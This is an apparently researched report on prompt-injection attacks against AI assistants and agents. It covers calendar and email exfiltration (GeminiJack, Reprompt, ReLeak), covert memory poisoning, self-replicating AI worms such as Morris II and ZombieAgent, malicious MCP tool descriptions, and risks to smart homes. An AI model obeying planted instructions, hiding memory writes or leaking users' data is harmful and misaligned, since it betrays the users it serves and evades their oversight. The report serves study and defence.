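Gemini then gave the user a harmless reply while it summarised their private meetings, created a new calendar event and put the summary in the event's description. The attacker opened the event and read the summary. Google confirmed the finding and mitigated the flaw, according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026).

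Google Calendar's privacy controls are meant to keep details of private meetings from other people. They failed here because Gemini reads the calendar with its owner's permissions. Once the details were in a new event, who could see them depended on that event's settings.

Accounts differ on how the attacker came to see the event. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* describes Gemini adding the attacker to it, but also quotes Miggo as saying that the event was visible in "many enterprise calendar configurations". SiliconANGLE (2026) writes "some" instead of "many". If Gemini can add an attacker to the event, any stranger could use the method. If the attack depends on the company's sharing settings, it probably suits a colleague, who may already be able to see other people's calendars. Miggo's words fit the second explanation better, though no published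 count supports its claim that such settings are common.

### GeminiJack in Gemini Enterprise

Gemini Enterprise is Google's set of assistant tools for companies. Once an organisation connects it to sources such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs, employees can search all of them with one question. Noma Security discovered a flaw in this setup in June 2025 and reported it to Google the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Noma named the attack GeminiJack and published it that December.

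The attacker shares a document or sends an email or calendar invitation that contains instructions for Gemini. When an employee later runs a routine search, Gemini retrieves the planted text among the results. Following the instructions, Gemini searches the connected sources for confidential material and puts what it finds into the address of an image. When the employee's browser loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server, as in EchoLeak. The employee does not have to open the document or click anything.

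How much an attacker could take depended on which data sources an administrator had connected, which the employee might not know. Connecting only a set of product manuals would have left little to steal, while connecting everyone's mail and documents would have exposed years of correspondence to a single planted file. A Noma researcher said the attack could extract even lengthy emails, according to TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat*, but this claim comes only from the finder of the flaw. *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI* (Ticong, 2025) says the flaw affected millions of users, which is best read as the number who might have been exposed, not the number who lost data.

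SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reports that Noma called the flaw an "architectural weakness". Security companies often describe their discoveries this way, but Google's response gives the description some support. Ticong reports that Google changed how Gemini handles retrieved content and separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, the search platform that shared the flaw. According to Willison, vendors usually only block the route by which data leaves, so Google's changes went further than most.

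### Reprompt and the attacks that start with a link

In the first three cases, the assistant retrieved material that contained the attacker's text. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, in which the text arrived as the user's own question. The victim clicked a link to the genuine Copilot site, and Copilot ran a request contained in the link's address as though the victim had typed it. A defence that marks retrieved content as untrusted would not have marked this request.

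Copilot then put the victim's data in a web address on the attacker's server and opened it. Microsoft had a safeguard against such leaks, but Varonis found it covered only the first web request. The attacker's server could reply with further questions based on Copilot's previous answers, and the exchange continued even after the victim closed the tab. Varonis gives the victim's location, holiday plans and recently opened files as examples of what an attacker could ask for. Its statement that there was no limit on the type or amount of data is too strong, because Copilot could disclose only what it had access to.

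Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. Microsoft's enterprise product was not vulnerable to Reprompt, but in June, Taler (2026), in *SearchLeak*, showed that a similar link worked on the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. One click could expose the subject line of an email, which sometimes contains a login code, along with calendar details and company files. Microsoft has fixed that flaw too. It rated SearchLeak critical on its own scale, although the flaw scored a more moderate 6.5 out of 10 on the general scoring system for security flaws.

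### ReLeak, a year and a half after EchoLeak

After their company became part of Cato Networks, the researchers who found EchoLeak examined Microsoft 365 Copilot again, this time using AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts. Cato published the result on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* covers it.

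The entry was the same as before. The attacker sent an employee an email, Microsoft's classifier failed to stop it, and Copilot followed the instructions while handling a normal request. But the researchers had found three new ways out:

- Copilot put the data in the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched that address.
- Copilot created a document containing such an address, and Microsoft's background systems opened it. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
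- Copilot ran a program in an isolated environment that was supposed to have no access to the internet, and the program sent the data out anyway.

Microsoft patched the third flaw in September and the other two in November. Cato said it knew of no affected customers. Microsoft rates the third flaw as high severity in its public record, with a score of 8.6. The public records for the other two were still empty when Cato published, so Cato is the only source for their details. The researchers did not combine the three flaws in a single attack, though an attacker would need only one of them.

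ReLeak is good evidence for Willison's point about exits. Microsoft had closed the routes that EchoLeak used, but an email could still steer Copilot, and a team that knew the product well found other routes.

### Four ways out

| Way out | How the data leaves | User action after the trigger | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | The user's browser opens an address containing the data | A click | EchoLeak, first version | Remove links to outside sites |
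| Image | The browser requests the address automatically | None | EchoLeak, GeminiJack | Load images only from approved sites |
| Web address opened by the assistant | The vendor's servers request the address | None | Reprompt | Check every address before opening it |
| Ordinary product feature | The assistant writes the data where the attacker can read it | None | Miggo's calendar finding | Ask the user before creating or sharing anything |

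Links are the attacker's least reliable way to steal data because the victim may not click, but they can look harmless. In a flaw that Tenable (2025) reported to Google, the planted text reached Gemini through the user's search history. A greeting from the user was then enough to make Gemini reply with a link labelled "Click here" that could carry the user's location or saved personal details. Google withdrew the vulnerable version of the model in response.

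Browsers load images without a click, so vendors restrict the sites from which images may load. This blocks unknown sites, but an attacker can get around it through an approved service that fetches outside addresses on request, as Teams did in EchoLeak and Bing did in SearchLeak and ReLeak. A company that approves all of its own services must be sure that none of them can do this, which is difficult for one as large as Microsoft. A filter can also run too late. In SearchLeak, Copilot's answer appeared on the screen as the model wrote it, and the browser requested the image before the software had made the finished answer safe.

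Companies can find it harder still to spot a web address that the assistant opens itself, because assistants routinely fetch pages and the request comes from the vendor's servers, not an office computer. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another one-click attack on Copilot Personal that used this route when the victim had connected a Gmail account. In a test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password. Microsoft patched the flaw on 18 August 2026, more than eight months after Varonis reported it in December 2025.

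Vendors could block much of this route by letting an assistant open only addresses that the user typed or that a search returned. Users would lose little, because they rarely need an assistant to compose a web address. This restriction would not protect against a link like Reprompt's unless the software also stopped treating text in a link as if the user had typed it.

### Why ordinary features are the hardest to block

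The defences against the first three ways of getting data out all check for an outside address. Miggo's attack didn't use one, so a filter on links, images or web requests would have missed it. Gemini wrote the data into an event on the user's own calendar, and Google's servers then showed the event to the people its settings allowed.

The event itself could also have been legitimate. A manager might ask Gemini to summarise the week's meetings and put the summary in an event for the team. An attack could produce the same tool call and text, and the only difference would be whether the manager asked for them. Software cannot detect that difference by inspecting the output. It has to trace the action back to the request, but the attacker's text and the user's question are in the same context.

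A calendar assistant that cannot create events is not much use, so Google cannot simply remove the feature. It could have Gemini ask before creating an event, or make the event private if outside text was in Gemini's context. Either rule would probably have stopped the attack as Miggo described it. But the first would make users answer more questions, and the second would hide some events from colleagues who were meant to see them. Google would also need similar rules for shared documents, comments, file names and replies to invitations, since each can carry text to another person.

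The extra event stays on the calendar with the stolen summary in it, whereas a request for an image leaves nothing that an ordinary user would notice. A user who opens the event can see what the attacker learned, and an administrator can search for similar ones. This helps only after the theft, and an attacker who can edit the event could remove the evidence.

### Zero-click, one-click and daily habits

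In phone security, a zero-click attack usually takes effect as soon as a message arrives, and a one-click attack needs the victim to open a link. Researchers use "zero-click" more loosely for assistants. Reddy and Gujral apply it to EchoLeak because the user only has Copilot process the email, but the user still has to ask Copilot something first. Noma applies it to GeminiJack on the same grounds, since a routine search sets off the attack, as SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains. Nassi and colleagues' term "1/2-click" would describe all of these attacks more accurately.

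The distinction between attacks that need a click and those that don't still matters in practice, because a link gives the recipient a chance to refuse and the company's filters something to inspect. That protection was weak in Reprompt and SearchLeak because the links led to real Microsoft sites, so checking the address would have reassured a careful user. In the zero-click cases, the user saw nothing suspicious, having asked a normal question and received what looked like a normal answer.

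Some attacks work only if the user asks the assistant about their calendar, but habit makes that question almost certain. If someone asks about their schedule on 60% of working days, independently from one day to the next, the chance that they ask at least once in five working days is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The attacker does not need to persuade anyone, as long as the assistant still reads the planted entry when the user asks. With a phishing link, someone who ignored it on Monday has little reason to go back to it on Thursday. For a person who checks their calendar through the assistant every morning, an attack that needs a question about the calendar is therefore only slightly harder to carry out than one that needs no action from the user.

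An attacker can also use the assistant to get someone to open a phishing email. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose emails combined a conventional lure for the reader with hidden instructions for an assistant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary could present it as legitimate or urgent and push them to open it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was or how often the hidden instructions worked. The usual advice to be wary of unexpected emails is harder to follow when the user's own assistant recommends opening one.

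## Attacks that persist and spread

If planted text affects only the conversation in which an assistant reads it, the attack ends when the user closes that conversation. To do more, the text has to get back into the assistant's context later. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen:

- **Retrieval-dependent persistence.** The text stays in an email, invitation or document and has no effect until the assistant retrieves that item again, as in the calendar attacks.
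- **Retrieval-independent persistence.** The text gets into the assistant's own long-term memory, such as Gemini's Saved Info or ChatGPT's memories. The software supplies these memories in every later conversation, whatever the user asks about.

Brodt and colleagues write that an attack is likely to reactivate if its text is in a stored item, and guaranteed to if the text is in the assistant's memory. The guarantee is only that the text will return to the context. A false memory about someone's diet, for example, may make no difference until they ask about food.

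Deleting a planted invitation does not delete a memory that the assistant has already saved from it, so the memory has to be removed separately. The memory may look like something the user once said, with no sender's address to show otherwise.

### A false memory from one email

When Rehberger planted false memories in Gemini, it displayed a notice that something had been saved. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker could plant a false memory without the user noticing. It studies personal agents such as OpenClaw, which run continuously, handle the user's mail and decide for themselves what to write in their notes.

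The attacker could send one email and received no feedback. The attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the false memory, did not reveal this in its reply to the user, and behaved differently in a later session because of the memory.

The team trained a program called MemGhost to write such emails, using a local imitation of a personal agent. They scored each email by whether the agent stored the memory and whether its reply revealed the attack. In 56 cases not used in training, MemGhost's emails succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running Sonnet 4.6.

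These rates assume that users do not inspect the agent's memory or watch its tool calls, which is realistic for most people. OpenClaw keeps its memories in readable text files, but users have to go into the file system of the computer it runs on to find them. The team did not test Gemini or Alexa+, so the results do not carry over directly to those assistants. But they suggest that the software, rather than the model, should announce each new memory, because an attacker who controls the model's reply can keep the model from mentioning it.

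### Scheduled tasks and shared accounts

A poisoned memory has no effect until someone starts a conversation, whereas a scheduled task runs by itself. In its notification study, SafeBreach got Gemini to save a false name for the user and to create a task that read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. The team's earlier calendar attacks could not reach either feature.

With the daily task in place, the attacker no longer depends on the user's habits. An attacker who knew the task ran at eight could send a new message shortly before then, and Gemini would read it without the user asking anything. SafeBreach did not demonstrate this step.

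Users may also find it hard to notice what happens in a scheduled run. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model processes the run as it would a user's request, but the agent typically notifies the user only when a preset condition is met, such as a share price passing a threshold. There may also be nobody there to answer a confirmation prompt, in which case the product has to drop the action, postpone it or go ahead without an answer.

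Gemini's memory belongs to the user's Google account, not to one phone. SafeBreach therefore warns that a false memory planted by a notification read on a phone could also affect Gemini on the user's tablet, computer or smart speaker. SafeBreach presents this as a possibility, but it follows fairly directly from how the feature works. Resetting the phone would not remove the false memory, though deleting it from the account should clear it everywhere. On a shared speaker, the false memory might affect answers to people who never received the attacker's message.

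### The Morris II email worm

A worm is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) includes an early mock-up of a worm for AI assistants. Given a planted email, a model produced commands to send the same email to three contacts. No mail system was connected, and the researchers gave the model the email and the contact list themselves.

A year later, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built an email assistant and tested a worm on it. They called the worm Morris II, after the one that spread across the internet in 1988. Their assistant used retrieval-augmented generation, which means that it stored past emails, fetched the ones most similar to each new message and gave them to the model as context for the reply. The worm spreads as follows:

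1. The attacker emails Alice. The email contains an instruction to copy that same instruction into any reply, along with private details from her other emails.
2. Alice's assistant stores the email.
3. Bob writes to Alice, and her assistant retrieves the attacker's email as relevant background.
4. The model writes a reply containing the instruction and some of Alice's private details, and the assistant sends it to Bob.
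5. Bob's assistant stores the reply. The next person who writes to Bob may receive a copy too.

Cohen and colleagues express the central idea as a property of the model G. Given the planted text x between harmless pieces of text w and y, the model produces

G(w + x + y) → payload + x

where the payload is the stolen data or other harmful content. Because x is also in the output, it can do the same to the next model that reads it. In this design the stolen data goes to Bob, so it embarrasses Alice without necessarily reaching the attacker.

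For the test, the researchers took 50 real emails from the account of one of them, half received and half sent. Each received email in turn played the part of Bob's message, while the other 49 and the worm sat in the store. They varied the number of emails the assistant retrieved from 5 to 50, which gave 250 queries, and ran the test with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The results for Gemini were:

| Emails retrieved | Chance that the worm is among them | Copied itself and leaked data, if retrieved | Spread to a new assistant |
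|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | Once in 10–20 emails received |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | Once in 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | About once in 10 |

When the assistant retrieves more emails, the worm is more likely to be among them, but Gemini copied the worm's instruction less reliably from a long context. The worm therefore spread best when the assistant retrieved a moderate number of emails. GPT-4 also copied the instruction every time when the assistant retrieved few emails. For large numbers of emails, the paper gives two contradictory sets of GPT-4 figures.

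The scoring counted copying only if it was exact, but it counted a single leaked address or phone number as theft.

A revised version of the study replaced the researcher's mailbox with 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). About one in five emails the model generated compromised a new assistant. Cohen and colleagues again used their own assistant in a laboratory to avoid releasing a worm.

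The researchers who built Morris II call it a zero-click worm. The term is loose here, as it is for EchoLeak, because the recipient's software still has to store the email, retrieve it later and use it to write an outgoing message.

### What would limit a worm in a real mail system

A worm keeps growing only if each infected mailbox infects more than one other on average. As a rough illustration, each infected mailbox causes N × p × v new infections, where N is how many people receive emails written by the infected assistant, p is the chance that an email passes the worm on to a vulnerable assistant, and v is the share of recipients who have one. If N is 40 and p is 0.2, as in the Enron test, the result is 8v, so the worm dies out if fewer than one recipient in eight has a vulnerable assistant. Colleagues often use the same product, so a worm could spread through one company but have difficulty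 spreading beyond it.

Reviewing drafts would lower p considerably. In the examples Cohen and colleagues print, the reply begins with two copies of the instruction and ends with a list of addresses, so anyone who looked at the draft would notice something was wrong. The danger is much greater with assistants that answer mail unattended.

Limiting an assistant to the user's contacts would help less, since this kind of worm spreads between people who already email each other. Keeping strangers' emails out of the retrieval store could block the attacker's first email, but not the later copies, which come from colleagues.

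Cohen and colleagues propose a filter, the Virtual Donkey, that compares the model's input with its output and blocks suspicious repetition. In their tests it caught every worm and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless emails. At a company whose assistants write 10,000 emails a day, that rate would produce 150 false alarms a day. Brodt and colleagues expect such a filter to need frequent updating as attackers change how the text replicates. The filter also acts only after the first mailbox has taken in the worm.

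According to MediaPost, the 2024 paper also suggests monitoring traffic between assistants and mail servers. A mail provider could spot many messages containing the same unusual passage. A vendor that runs its assistant on its own servers can fix a flaw for every customer at once, whereas victims of a conventional worm may each have to install a patch.

Cohen and colleagues predicted in 2024 that such worms would appear in real products within a few years and do significant damage. The later cases below are also demonstrations by researchers.

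### ZombieAgent and later worms

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, combined a poisoned memory with a way of spreading. It targeted ChatGPT when connected to the user's email. OpenAI had tried to keep memory and connectors apart by stopping ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat that had used a connector, and from opening an attacker's web addresses stored in memory. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open the mailbox.

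The victim had to share a malicious file with ChatGPT only once. The file planted two rules in ChatGPT's memory. The first required it to look for an email with a particular subject before answering any message, and to follow the instructions in that email. The second required it to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The email contained the attacker's web addresses, so the memory did not have to contain them. An attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending another email with the same subject, though Radware does not describe doing so.

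In a separate demonstration of an attack called ZombieAgent, a malicious email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox and pass them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same email to each address. SecurityWeek describes the same process. Brodt and colleagues list ZombieAgent as self-replicating, but in Morris II the victims' own assistants send the copies. Blocking one server could stop ZombieAgent's spread, and its emails do not come from a colleague's account. But the attack works even if the assistant cannot send mail, and it leaves no strange draft for the user to notice.

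Radware reported the flaws to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. Radware claims a 100% success rate for an improved version of the attack but does not give the number of attempts.

Research in 2026 has moved on to worms that pass between personal agents:

- *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a self-copying attack among OpenClaw agents. It dismisses earlier worms as confined to "toy sandboxes" and to a single hop from one victim to the next. The criticism of the test conditions is fair, but Cohen and colleagues did study how Morris II performed over several hops. OpenClaw has more than 40,000 active installations, a figure that describes the possible reach of a worm and not the number of agents infected.
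- *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes attacks that cross three hops between different agent systems and survive summarising and paraphrasing. That would weaken any defence that looks for identical text.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm that carries its own language model and uses it to work out how to break into each computer. Unlike a worm that spreads through AI assistants, it does not depend on the victim having one.

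### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues use the word "promptware" for prompts built to behave like malware inside an application that uses a language model. They divide such attacks into seven stages, adapting the "kill chain" that security analysts use for conventional intrusions, and apply these stages to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The counts below come from adding up the entries in their table of cases.

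| Stage | What happens | Cases (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something its training or instructions should prevent | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The planted text makes the model find out which files, tools and agents it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text remains available for later use | 17 |
| Command and control | The assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
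| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, apps or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, operates a device or does other harm | 36 |

An attack can skip stages. Command and control is the most demanding stage because the attacker needs a lasting foothold and an assistant that fetches material from the internet. Two attacks have reached it. One, from October 2024, used ChatGPT's memory to make it return repeatedly to a web page where the attacker could post new instructions. The other is Reprompt, which targeted Microsoft's Copilot.

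Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown steadily more complex. They report at least 21 cases with four or more stages in their abstract, at least 15 in their introduction, and 22 in their table. Fifteen of the 22 date from 2025 or January 2026, so the introduction may count only the recent ones.

| Period | Cases | Average number of stages | Cases with four or more | Most stages in one case |
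|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 2.7 | 0 | 3 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3.8 | 7 (58%) | 5 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 4.0 | 15 (71%) | 5 |

Most of the increase in the average came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figure is based on three cases. The average has hardly risen since. Morris II already had five stages in March 2024, and no later case in the review has more.

Seven of the 21 recent cases concern coding assistants, which can often run programs and reach passwords. They do not explain the increase, because without them the share of cases with four or more stages is still 71% (ten of 14). But the coding-assistant cases are weak evidence about attacks on a kitchen speaker. So is AgentHopper, which the review lists as a worm, because it also spread through coding tools.

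The stage counts also depend on generous definitions. EchoLeak is counted as persistent because its email stayed in the mailbox. By that standard, almost any attack through mail or a calendar would gain a stage. Reprompt is counted as persistent because it lasted through one session, although Brodt and colleagues define persistence as surviving from one session to another.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Brodt and colleagues chose incidents they considered prominent, including some of Nassi's own work. Most are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish attacks that do something new. Meanwhile, assistants have gained memories, connectors and tools, which make additional stages possible. The review is decent evidence that researchers can do more with a planted prompt than they could in 2023, but it cannot show whether criminals' attacks have changed in the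 same way.

An attack also doesn't need many stages to be costly. In November 2024, someone posing as an administrator got Freysa, an AI agent in control of a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer $47,000. The attack had only three stages, and it is the first case that Brodt and colleagues credit with a real financial impact.

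## Letting outside agents into homes and accounts

Google could respond to the calendar attacks with a filter and confirmation prompts because it had built the model, the calendar agent and the connection to the shutters. If a household lets another company's agent control the same shutters, Google can only accept or refuse the agent's commands. The other company decides how its model handles text written by strangers and when to ask the user for confirmation.

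Outside agents usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024, and products including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot use it, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. Because the standard is shared, a heating company can write a single connector for all agents, including agents it has never tested.

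### How MCP works

The AI application contains an MCP client. The service runs an MCP server, which offers the client a set of tools. A typical session goes like this:

1. **Connection.** The user gives the client the server's web address.
2. **Authorisation.** The user logs in to the service and agrees to let the agent in. The service issues a token, a string of characters that the client sends with each request in place of a password.
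3. **Tool descriptions.** The server sends the client a list of its tools, with a description of each in ordinary language and the values it needs. The client puts these descriptions into the model's context so that the model can choose between them.
4. **Call.** The user asks for something. The model picks a tool and fills in the values, and the client sends the call to the server.
5. **Result.** The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the client adds to the context.

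Authorisation is optional in the MCP standard. According to the US National Security Agency's guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), many developers leave it out, and those who include it often don't separate permission to read from permission to change or delete. Engadget's *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* links security flaws of this kind to data breaches. Even a valid token shows only that the user gave the agent access at some point, not that they wanted a particular call.

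### Descriptions, results and updates

MCP gives an attacker three ways in: the tool descriptions, the data that tools return, and later changes to the server.

A tool description should explain what the tool is for, but its author can add other instructions. The model may read them even if the user never asks for that tool, because clients commonly load descriptions in advance. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description steered the agent into handing over the user's WhatsApp messages without asking the user. In this account, the trusted server only answered requests from an authorized client. An attacker can also give a tool the same name as a trusted one, and clients often have no strict way to tell them apart.

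The user has to connect the malicious server first, which makes this attack harder to carry out than one sent by email. But people have little help judging connectors. When the smart-home company Homey opened its platform to ChatGPT and Claude, it told users that no curated app stores for AI agents existed yet.

Returned data carries the same risk as a calendar invitation, and each new connector adds to that risk. The damage depends on how much the agent can access. On GitHub, where programmers store code, users of the MCP server gave its tools access to all their projects. A malicious or compromised tool could copy material from a private project into a public one. Limiting the tools' access to a single project would have prevented this.

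A server can also change after the user has approved it. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without new approval, and that users often aren't told. An operator who runs the server remotely can change it without the user installing an update. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the malicious server showed a harmless description when it was installed and switched to a malicious one after its second use, so even a careful check at installation would have found nothing wrong.

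The newsletter AI Central reports that postmark-mcp, an email connector, was legitimate at first but later began secretly sending the emails it processed to an outsider. It says the malicious code came in "across fifteen versions", which could mean that the code built up gradually or that it followed fifteen harmless versions. One sentence in a newsletter is thin evidence for such details. Still, the mechanism is plausible and does not need prompt injection, because the connector can copy every email it handles even when the model behaves perfectly.

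### Google's Home MCP server

Google opened Home MCP to early users on 16 September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* that its documentation lists Claude, Hermes, OpenClaw and Google's own Antigravity as agents that can connect. Any other agent that supports MCP can connect too. A connected agent can access every device in the user's Google Home, from doorbells and thermostats to light bulbs, along with the history of past events.

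Mynavi News' *Google「Home MCP」早期提供開始、ClaudeなどAIエージェントからGoogle Homeを操作・分析* (2026) names the server's five tools. The last column of the table is an inference from what the tools do, because nobody appears to have published an attack through Home MCP.

| Tool | What it does | What an attacker could gain by steering the agent |
|---|---|---|
| list_homes | Gets the structure of the home | An idea of the layout |
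| list_home_resources | Lists the devices and their attributes | The right device to operate, without guessing |
| list_home_states | Gets the current state of each device | Whether the doors are locked now |
| list_home_history | Searches past changes and events | When the residents usually leave and return |
| run_home_actions | Operates devices | Control of the heating or lights |

One difficulty for a stranger in the 2025 attacks on Gemini was guessing a command that the victim's home would recognise. The device list removes that difficulty, because an agent that can look up the devices can work out the command itself.

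Four of the five tools only read data, but they can reveal a lot about a household. Google's early testers built agents that summarised footage from several cameras and counted the week's loads of laundry. A parent could ask what the children did when they got home and receive the video clips. Agents can also play a spoken message through a Google Home speaker, for example to announce that a long task is finished. An attacker who controlled the agent could presumably play other messages.

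Google bars agents from unlocking doors and from other sensitive operations, and limits how often they can make requests. The request limit could stop an agent from flashing the lights all night, but not from turning off the heating, which takes a single command. Mynavi News mentions asking whether the home is locked as one use, so a burglar who steered the agent might still learn when the home is unlocked.

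Tom's Guide's *Google just made a huge smart home move* points out that an agent can't connect until the user authorises it. The user can also withdraw access at any time in the Google Home app or on the Google account page. These controls keep out agents the user never chose, but they offer less protection when an authorised agent follows instructions in text written by someone else.

Few homes are exposed for now. Home MCP is available only in English and only to US subscribers to Google Home Premium Advanced, and Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* gives the price as $20 a month. Users have to create a project in Google's cloud service, set up a consent screen and generate credentials. Google suggests asking the agent to do this setup, and Constantin found that the prompt Google supplied for this still pointed to a test server. Some people will therefore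 give an agent access to their home through settings they never looked at.

Google warns that connecting an agent can lead to "unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. But it leaves the choice of agent to users, who have no practical way to compare how well agents resist planted text.

### Amazon, Home Assistant and OpenClaw

Shivam explains that Amazon makes Alexa+ the primary agent for its services and connected devices, while Google also lets outside agents operate the home. Amazon's approach keeps the model and the device controls with one company, which can add checks to both. But users depend on that company's judgement and can't switch to an agent that better resists planted text.

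Home Assistant is open-source software that people run on a computer at home. Its own assistant, Assist, works mainly from a fixed list of commands, much like the voice assistants of the 2010s. Users can add a language model that runs on a cloud company's servers or on their own hardware, as Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) explains. A local model keeps the household's data away from a cloud company but can still follow instructions planted in the text it reads.

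Home Assistant also has an MCP server for outside agents. Shivam writes that users choose which devices to expose to an agent one by one, but Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, the project's own documentation, gives a less reassuring picture. There are two built-in sets of tools:

- **Device control** covers only the devices that the user has exposed to voice assistants.
- **Home Assistant** can read every device, log and history entry, and can "perform any action".

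A new installation offers both sets by default, plus any that other add-ons bring in later. Only an administrator can connect an agent this way, which keeps out guests and children but gives the agent an administrator's powers. The documentation mentions no ban like Google's on unlocking doors. Users can switch the main connection to read-only, but that option is off by default.

Claude asks for permission before it uses one of these tools, unless the user tells it to stop asking. That check is built into Claude, so a household that connects a different agent may not get it. Agents that run in the cloud also need the home's server to be reachable from the internet, which brings back the older problem of outsiders attacking it directly.

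Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client* also lets the household's own assistant use tools from an outside server, for example to search the web. A malicious search server could then send its tool descriptions to the model that controls the lights.

OpenClaw goes further because its owner also runs the agent, and so has to install security fixes. Selora's *OpenClaw for the Home* presents OpenClaw as a way to control a home by text message, but names security vulnerabilities as the company's biggest reservation. Selora sells managed installations of Home Assistant, so it has a commercial reason to stress the risks of running a system without help. Better evidence comes from the experiments in which researchers used a single email to plant a false memory in OpenClaw and had an attack copy itself between OpenClaw agents, though these were not incidents in people's homes.

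### When an email can set the heating

Suppose a household has one agent with two connectors. The mail connector can search and read messages, and the heating connector can read and set the temperature. The mail provider has judged that a malicious email could at worst distort a summary. The heating company has judged that only an agent the customer has authorised can change the temperature. Each judgement is correct for that company's own connector.

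1. A stranger sends an email containing an instruction about the heating.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the new mail.
3. The mail server returns the messages, including the stranger's.
4. The model now has the instruction and the description of the heating tool in the same context. It follows the instruction and calls the tool.
5. The heating server finds a valid token and a temperature within the permitted range, so it turns up the heating.

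The user approved access to email on one consent screen and to heating on another, perhaps months apart, without knowingly approving a path from a stranger's email to the boiler. Neither vendor approved that path either, and neither would have found it by testing its own connector.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Mail provider | The agent read some messages | The heating command that followed |
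| Heating company | An authorised agent set the temperature | The email that led to the command |
| User | A summary and, later, a hot house | The connection between them, unless the agent shows its tool calls |
| Whoever runs the agent | The email, the command and their order | Whether the user wanted the command |

Only the party that runs the agent can see the whole path from the email to the tool call that turns on the heating. For Claude or ChatGPT, that is normally the company behind it, and for OpenClaw it is the owner. Even that party may not be able to tell from the email and the tool call whether the user wanted the heating on. According to the NSA, many MCP products keep minimal logs or none, so the record may also be missing.

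Information can also travel from the home to an attacker. If the mail connector can send messages, the agent meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft even before it is connected to the home. Once it is connected, a stranger could use an email to extract the home's history as well, including when the house is usually empty.

### How well agents handle a home

Agents also make mistakes without an attacker. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, October 2026) tested six models on smart-home tasks built around Home Assistant. It defined resilience as recovery from faults, such as a power failure or a device service going offline, and did not measure resistance to planted instructions.

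Each model ran in four setups. In the simplest, the model answered in one attempt. In the second, software first improved the prompt using training examples. In the third, called ReAct, the model reasoned, acted and observed the result in a loop. The fourth, called Reflexion, added a model that evaluated the agent's progress, and the agent kept up to three notes on what had gone wrong.

The first test used 250 requests from the hardest part of a public benchmark, where each request involves several devices and mixes valid and invalid instructions. The second used 25 fault scenarios that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and the researchers checked. The score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which gives some credit for partly correct answers. P is the share of the agent's commands that were correct, and R is the share of the correct commands that the agent gave.

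| Model | Devices, one attempt | Devices, improved prompt | Devices, ReAct | Faults, one attempt | Faults, ReAct | Faults, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.7% | 88.6% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 42.3% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86.2% | 86.2% | 85.3% | 43.8% | 44.7% | 44.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 86.3% | 89.9% | 88.0% | 47.0% | 48.6% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.0% | 85.4% | 77.7% | 43.7% | 46.6% | 41.1% |
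| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.4% | 52.4% | 45.4% | 41.2% | 41.3% | 41.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.3% | 37.7% | 27.7% | 41.2% | 37.6% | 33.2% |

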